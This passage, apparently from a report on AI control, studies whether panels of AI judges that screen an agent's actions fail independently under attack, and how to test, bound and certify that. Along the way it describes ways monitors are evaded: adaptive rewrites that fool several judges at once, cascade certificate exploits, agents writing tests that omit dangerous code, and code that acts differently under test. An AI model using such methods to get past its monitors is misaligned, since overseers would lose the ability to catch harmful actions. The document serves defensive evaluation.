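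The guarantee is much weaker than what developers usually want to claim. Suppose an attacker can fool the strongest of three judges on 30% of targets and each of the others on 60%. If the judges failed independently under attack, the attacker would fool all three on 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 11% of targets. Without evidence of independence, the developer can claim only that the attacker fools all three on at most 30% of targets, the rate for the strongest judge alone.

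## What evidence would show that judges fail independently under attack

To claim 11% instead of 30% for the panel in the last example, a developer needs evidence that its judges fail independently under attack. Judges can fail independently against one attacker but not another, so the developer first has to state which attacker the claim covers.

### A claim that a test could refute

The table shows how such a claim might look for two judges that screen actions proposed by an AI agent:

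| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Judges | Judge A and judge B, each with a fixed model version and a fixed prompt |
| Combining rule | Both must approve, and a referral to a human counts as a rejection |
| Attacker's knowledge | The design of the panel, both prompts and each judge's verdict on every try |
| Possible changes | Any change to the text, as long as it still contains the dangerous action |
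| Budget | 500 tries and one working day per target |
| Targets | Dangerous actions drawn at random from a stated collection |
| Failure rates | The attacker fools each judge alone on 30% of targets and both with one input on at most 9% |
| Expiry | 30 days, or sooner if a model, a prompt or the known attack methods change |

The claim of independence has to include each judge's separate failure rate, because if this attacker could fool each judge on only 9% of targets, the same 9% joint rate would mean that the judges always fail together.

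A small change in how a study defines a miss can reverse a conclusion. Yang allowed each judge to refer an action to a human instead of approving or blocking it, and one judge did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Five of the study's conclusions depended on whether these referrals counted as catches or misses.

Someone also has to decide whether a rewritten input still contains the dangerous action. Testers have a reason to count doubtful cases as successes, and the developer has a reason to dismiss them. An outside reviewer could decide, or a program could carry out the action in an isolated copy of the system to check.

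### Counting wrongful approvals

He and Yu propose a claim about the whole committee instead of pairs of judges. Suppose that a committee has N judges and approves a request when at least q of them do. Let f be the number of judges that an attacker might control outright. Let e be a limit on how many of the other judges wrongly approve the same bad request, which holds except with some small probability. A bad request can then collect at most f + e approvals, so the committee rejects it if

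q > f + e

A high threshold also blocks good requests. If up to u honest judges might fail to approve a good request, and the f judges under the attacker's control don't vote, the threshold q can be at most N − f − u. q must also be more than (N + f)/2 so that the committee never approves two conflicting requests.

He and Yu illustrate these conditions with invented figures for seven judges, one of which an attacker might control:

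| Committee | e | u | Approvals needed to stop bad requests | Approvals available for good requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of one model | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Judges from three model families | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

No threshold works for the seven copies. The mixed committee can use a threshold of five, which also satisfies the condition on conflicting requests.

This claim has an advantage over one based on phi because e counts what an attacker needs, which is several wrongful approvals of the same request. But an evaluator still has to estimate e, and the method He and Yu illustrate doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the requests.

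Suppose an evaluator runs the committee on 500 bad requests. Two or more judges wrongly approve 40 of them, and three or more wrongly approve 10. The 95% upper confidence bound on the share of bad requests that fool three or more judges is about 3.4%. If the evaluator accepts a 5% chance that a bad request fools more than e judges, e is 2. An attacker who learns which requests fool three or more judges can submit only those, and every one will exceed the limit.

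The formal definition of e for a domain is stricter than this calculation because it is set by the worst bad request in the domain, not a typical one. Against an attacker who chooses the requests, He and Yu recommend either a limit that holds for everything the attacker could do or a larger f that includes the judges the attacker could influence. Their formula turns a limit on wrongful approvals into a safe threshold, but the developer needs other evidence that the limit holds under attack.

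### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks five kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation on benign data | How often the judges fail together on ordinary inputs | Inputs that an attacker would write |
| Transfer tests | That judges share a weakness, if an attack transfers | Inputs that an attacker could find by searching against all the judges |
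| Separate attacks on each judge | How well each judge resists these testers | Whether one input can fool all the judges |
| Joint attack by testers who know the panel's design | How often these testers can fool the whole panel | Better testers, larger budgets and new methods |
| Proof of robustness | That no input within a defined set of changes fools the panel | Every input outside that set |

The order reflects how directly each kind of evidence bears on joint failure under attack, but a proof is not always more useful than a test. If an attacker can rewrite the whole response, a developer learns more about that attacker from a joint test in which the testers could do the same than from a proof that covers five changed words.

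Theorems about panels often assume that judges fail independently under attack, so they can't show that a real panel's judges do. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if models fail independently under attack, a majority vote's chance of failing falls exponentially with the number of models. It proves a similar result for weakly correlated models. If an attacker fools each judge on 30% of targets and the judges fail independently, a majority vote of nine judges fails on 9.9% of targets and a majority vote of 25 fails on 1.7%.

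Attacks on a panel are informative only if the testers adapt the attacks to that panel. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a small secondary check in which testers attacked two judges together, using 34 malicious goals that the judges had originally flagged. The testers had 12 rewrites of each goal and used whichever worked best, which raised the miss rate by 45 percentage points for one judge and 64 for the other. For 41% of the goals, a single rewrite got past both judges.

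If the judges missed none of these goals before the rewriting, independence would predict a joint rate of 29%, and the highest possible rate would be 45%. The observed 41% is therefore close to complete overlap. But the researchers selected both the goals and the rewrites, and they calculated no joint confidence interval. They say that the test does not establish that combining judges generally fails. Twelve prepared rewrites are also a much weaker attack than an open-ended search, so a determined attacker could exceed 41%.

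### A joint test with numbers

Suppose one group of testers attacks judge A alone, a second group attacks judge B alone, and a third attacks both judges at once. Each group makes one attempt on each of the same 300 targets, where an attempt means spending the full budget on one target. The groups are separate so that no tester carries over what they learned from one condition to another.

The testers fool each judge alone on 90 targets, or 30%. Independence predicts that they will fool both with one input on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of targets, which is 27. The joint test could then come out in several ways:

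| Joint successes out of 300 | Joint success rate | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 27% | Strong dependence, close to the 30% maximum |
| 27 | 9% | Consistent with independence |
| 0 | 0% | Far fewer than independence predicts |

With 81 joint successes, the 95% interval for the joint rate is about 22% to 32%. The separate rates are also uncertain, but allowing for this only widens the range predicted under independence to between 7% and 11.5%, so chance cannot explain the gap.

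The extra joint failures might still come from the targets rather than a blind spot. Suppose half the targets are easy and half are impossible, and the testers fool each judge on 60% of the easy ones, with the judges' failures otherwise unrelated. Each judge then fails on 30% of all targets, but the joint rate is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18%, which gives 54 successes instead of the 27 expected if failures were independent across all targets. The panel fails the graded test of adversarial independence either way, but the developer would respond differently to each cause. Attacking judge A twice with fresh random choices helps separate the two explanations, as the control runs without safeguards did in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*.

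A result of 27 matches the prediction exactly, but with samples of this size, the true joint rate could still be anywhere from about 35% below the product of the separate rates to 54% above it. To rule out a joint rate more than 25% above the product, a developer would need at least 800 attempts in each condition, even if the judges really are independent.

With no joint successes in 300 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the joint rate is

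1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

A common shortcut for estimating the bound is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 1% here. Reducing the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

This bound applies only to those testers, with that budget, on similar targets. It also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers made 30 attempts on each of ten targets, and every attempt on a given target has the same outcome, they have only ten independent results and the bound is 26%. Even a true rate of 1% can be too high for some uses, because an attacker with 200 suitable targets would have an 87% chance of succeeding on at least one.

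Zero joint successes should also make the developer suspicious of the test. If testers can fool each judge on 30% of targets and the judges are independent, the chance of no joint success in 300 attempts is about 5 in 10 trillion. Each judge may catch what the other misses. But the testers may instead have spent the joint condition sending judge B inputs they had made for judge A, or their software for searching against both judges may not have worked.

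### Testing the testers

A developer can check how well the testers find failures by planting a known one in a copy of the panel. The developer trains the copied judges to approve any response with some rare and harmless feature. The testers then attack the copy with the same budget they use on the real panel, without knowing whether it contains a planted failure. The developer must keep the copy out of real use.

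Suppose that the developer repeats this 20 times with different planted failures and the testers find 12 of them, or 60%. Before the test of the real panel, the developer thought there was a 50% chance that its judges shared a comparable failure. The testers then attack the real panel and find nothing. The developer can update the 50% in three steps:

1. The chance that a failure exists and the testers miss it is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.
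2. The chance that no failure exists, in which case the testers find nothing, is 0.5 × 1 = 0.50.
3. Given that the testers found nothing, the chance that a failure exists is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50) = 29%.

The clean result is useful evidence, but a 29% chance of a shared failure is too high to treat the judges as independent. A developer who started at 90% instead of 50%, perhaps because all the judges share a base model, would still be at 78% after the same result. For a clean result to lower the estimate from 50% to 5%, the testers would have to be able to find about 95% of planted failures.

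Twenty trials also leave the detection rate uncertain. The 95% interval for 12 detections in 20 trials is 36% to 81%, which puts the updated chance from 39% down to 16%.

The calculation applies only to failures that are about as hard to find as the planted ones. A judge that approves anything containing a particular word may be much easier to catch than one that misunderstands a type of financial transaction. The developer should therefore plant several kinds of failure and report the detection rate for each. If testers find nine in ten planted trigger words but only one in ten planted misunderstandings, a clean result is strong evidence that there are no other trigger words but almost no evidence that there are no other misunderstandings.

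Hiring a second team helps only if it can find failures the first team missed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a failure exists, and each team would find it 60% of the time. One clean result lowers that chance to 29%. A second lowers it to 14% if the teams' misses are independent, but leaves it at 29% if both teams use the same methods and miss the same failures. Developers can't assume that testers are independent, just as they can't assume it of judges, but they can check by giving both teams the same planted failures.

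Testing a panel of judges on a fixed list of inputs can't rule out a shared failure, because the panel can reject every input on the list and still share a failure on one that the testers never tried. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves a related result about removing a skill from a model. A finite set of deterministic tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs can't certify that the skill is gone, because the model could still have it on an untested input.

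### Proof within a defined set of changes

Proofs can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, did this for small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Their attacker knows everything about the networks and may change each pixel's brightness by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers calculated limits on the networks' outputs that hold for every allowed alteration.

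They call a unanimous ensemble robust on an image if no allowed alteration makes every network give the same wrong label. This is the strict form of adversarial independence, restricted to a defined set of changes. The table shows the best results for each size of ensemble:

| Networks | Certified images when all must agree | Certified images when the outputs are averaged | Ordinary images rejected because the networks disagree |
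|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | 72.7% | None |
| 2 | 77.3% | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 84.1% | 85.3% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 85.4% | 85.6% | 9.7% |

A certificate for the average also covers the unanimous ensemble. If every network gave the same wrong label its highest score, the average would too. So if the average can't be wrong on an image, the networks can't all output the same wrong label for it.

Jonas and Evans achieved these gains by training each network to resist alterations to particular digits, so that in the largest ensemble a different network specialised in each digit. This worked when all the networks had to agree, because the specialist alone could block a wrong answer. When the researchers instead tried to certify a majority vote of five networks from the networks' separate certificates, they could certify almost no images, because each image had at most one specialist and a majority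 requires three.

The method did not scale beyond tiny networks, and the researchers tested it only on handwritten digits. They also caution that an ensemble may seem more effective than it is unless certification or some other check shows that the networks' weaknesses differ.

Proving that each member of a panel is robust doesn't always prove that the panel is. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies a cascade, which consults classifiers in a fixed order and uses the first answer that comes with a certificate. Suppose the first classifier has no certificate for an image, and the second certifies the answer "7". On a slightly altered image, the first classifier might certify "1". Both certificates can be correct, yet the cascade's answer changes from "7" to "1" within the range that its own certificate was supposed to cover.

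Mangal and colleagues found such alterations for up to 88% of the images that a cascade classified correctly and certified. In the worst case, a cascade had a certified accuracy of 97% on test images, but an attack reduced its actual accuracy to 11%. They also proved that a form of weighted voting keeps the certificates valid. Consulting a second judge only when the first is unsure is similar to using a cascade, so a developer who does this can't assume that the judges' separate guarantees hold for the combined system.

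For language models, certificates usually limit how many words an attacker can change. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, run a model on many copies of a request, hide a different random selection of words in each, and decide by majority vote whether to refuse. A single judge could use the same method on responses. Suppose that a bad response has 200 words and each copy shows 20 of them:

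1. The judge rejects 95% of the copies of the original response.
2. The attacker replaces five words. A copy shows none of the new words with a probability of about 59%.
3. The attacker can't affect the verdicts on those copies. In the worst case, the judge switches to approval on all the other copies, which are 41% of the total.
4. The judge still rejects at least 95% − 41% = 54% of the copies, so the majority verdict stays the same.

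With six new words, the worst case falls to 48%, so the certificate covers five words. The condition that Cheng and colleagues print is less strict and would certify 26 words in this example. But with 26 new words, about 95% of the copies would show at least one of them, and the attacker could change the majority verdict. The printed condition therefore can't guarantee robustness.

Such a certificate for one judge also protects any panel that includes it and requires unanimous approval, because the panel can't approve a response that the judge is certain to reject. But Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the model's fixed instructions, and their certificate covers changes to only five words out of 200, while an attacker may be able to rewrite the whole text. *CluCERT* (2025) similarly criticises an earlier word-masking method's certificates as ineffective against changes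 that preserve meaning.

Other guarantees depend partly on measurements. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes that changing at least a certain number of characters in an attack stops it from working, except with a small probability that the developer estimates from data. The guarantee would not hold for an attack that survives such changes more often than the attacks in the data.

Certificates can also cover poisoned training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends a method in which the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. One poisoned document can then corrupt only one model. If seven of nine models vote to reject a response, an attacker has to corrupt at least three to reverse the result, so the vote is safe from any two poisoned documents. A developer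 who buys judges from different companies can't use this argument, because outsiders can't check whether the companies' training data overlap.

### Structural reasons to expect independence

A developer may also argue from how the system is built. He and Yu prove that counting judges' votes can't by itself guarantee a correct decision, because any set of votes that leads a committee to approve a good request could also occur for a bad one. A guarantee also needs support from outside the votes, such as a trusted program that checks the request, independent evidence or a justified limit on wrongful approvals.

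Showing judges different evidence can make their failures more independent. Suppose an AI agent asks to delete a database and claims the database is an unused copy. Judge A reads the agent's explanation, while judge B reads only the database's access records. An attacker who controls only the explanation can mislead A but not B. He and Yu instead give every judge the same evidence so that they all vote on the same case, but warn that shared evidence can matter more than differences between models.

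Judges that see separate evidence can still fail together. The attacker may be able to alter the access records too, or one faulty tool may collect both kinds of evidence. The judges may share a base model or a rubric that doesn't prohibit the action. Splitting the evidence also gives each judge less information, which may raise its own failure rate.

Checks that run code or verify proofs have a stronger claim to independence because persuasive text can't change their results. Yang measured what such a check adds, using text-matching rules that involve no language model. For each possible panel of three judges, Yang counted how many of the dangerous actions missed by the panel the rules would catch, and how many a fourth judge would catch:

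| Addition to the panel | Referral counts as a miss | Referral counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Text-matching rules | 17 to 28 | 3, 3, 3 and 22 |
| Fourth judge | 0 to 13 | 0, 0, 0 and 21 |

Adding the rules helped more than adding another judge, especially when Yang counted referrals as misses. On that count, even a weaker set of 50 rules, which missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself, caught two or three of the dangerous actions each panel missed. These figures come from actions that nobody had adapted to the rules.

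An attacker can still exploit what the program doesn't check. If the agent writes both the code and its tests, the code can pass because the tests leave out the dangerous part. Code may behave differently when it detects a test environment. A proof checker can't catch an error in the specification. If a language model translated the developer's requirements into that specification and misread them in the same way the judges do, the error can get past both the proof checker and the judges.

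Human review of a random sample works differently because the attacker can't know which responses a person will see. Suppose that reviewers examine 5% of everything the panel approves and recognise every bad response they see. A single bad response has a 95% chance of escaping review, but an attacker who gets 50 bad responses past the panel with the same method has a 92% chance of being caught at least once. If the reviewers recognise only 60% of the bad responses they see, the chance of catching the attacker falls to 78%.

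Random review therefore limits how long an attacker can exploit a shared failure, but it does little to prevent the first success. That may be enough for a panel that scores customer-service replies, where the developer can correct mistakes later, but not for one that approves irreversible actions.

Reviewers can also fail for the same reasons as the judges. They may see the same false evidence, follow the same incomplete rubric, or be persuaded by the same confident explanation. Some may rely on a summary from the same model that acts as a judge. The developer can test for this by mixing known bad responses into the sample and recording how many the reviewers catch with and without a summary. The developer must also keep the choice of sample secret, because an attacker who can predict which responses reviewers will see can target the others.

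Each of these arguments rules out some common causes, which can justify a stronger belief in independence before a joint test. A developer still needs the test to find out whether the remaining causes matter.

### Why results expire

Changing one judge's model creates a new panel. The new model may be more accurate on benign data and still approve an input that the old one rejected. If that judge was the only one that caught the input, the update creates a joint failure even though the other judges haven't changed. Changing a prompt that all the judges share can affect all of them at once.

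Providers may also change a model without the developer noticing. For one of the judges, Yang requested a model by a general name, and the provider used a different version in 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field that recorded which model had answered each call. The change affected the three collections of actions unevenly, so a comparison between collections would partly have compared two models. Yang's verdicts from earlier judges had no such field, so nobody can check whether the provider switched models there too.

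He and Yu suggest that a committee's measured limits should expire after 30 days at most. This is a rule of thumb, not a measurement of how long a result stays valid. They also recommend withdrawing the limits immediately if an audit finds an unsafe approval, or if a model version, a document collection that the judges search, or the format of an external tool changes. Until the developer has tested the committee again, the committee should use a much stricter voting threshold or refer requests to people. The developer also needs to record the model versions, prompts and tools behind each result so that changes can be detected.

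A new attack method can invalidate a test result even if the panel stays the same. The guard model in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* let through 3% of one attacker's attempts and 19% of another's. If the second attacker's method had appeared a month after a test with the first, the test result would have become misleading, and the developer could not have learned this from its records.

A valid proof still holds when someone invents a new attack, provided the attack stays within the set of input changes the proof covers, but the developer has to repeat the proof if the model changes. A test that found no joint failures becomes weaker evidence in both cases. A joint failure that testers have found remains evidence against the panel until the developer changes something and shows that the failure has gone. The developer can rerun the inputs that caused such failures after every update,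 which quickly shows whether an old failure has returned but not whether the update has created a new one.

The developer needs to retest regularly, even when it knows of no change, because attackers may have found methods it hasn't seen. The testers should use the best methods available, and the developer should plant new failures to measure the testers' detection rate again. Testers who have seen the old planted failures may find those more easily without being better at finding real ones.
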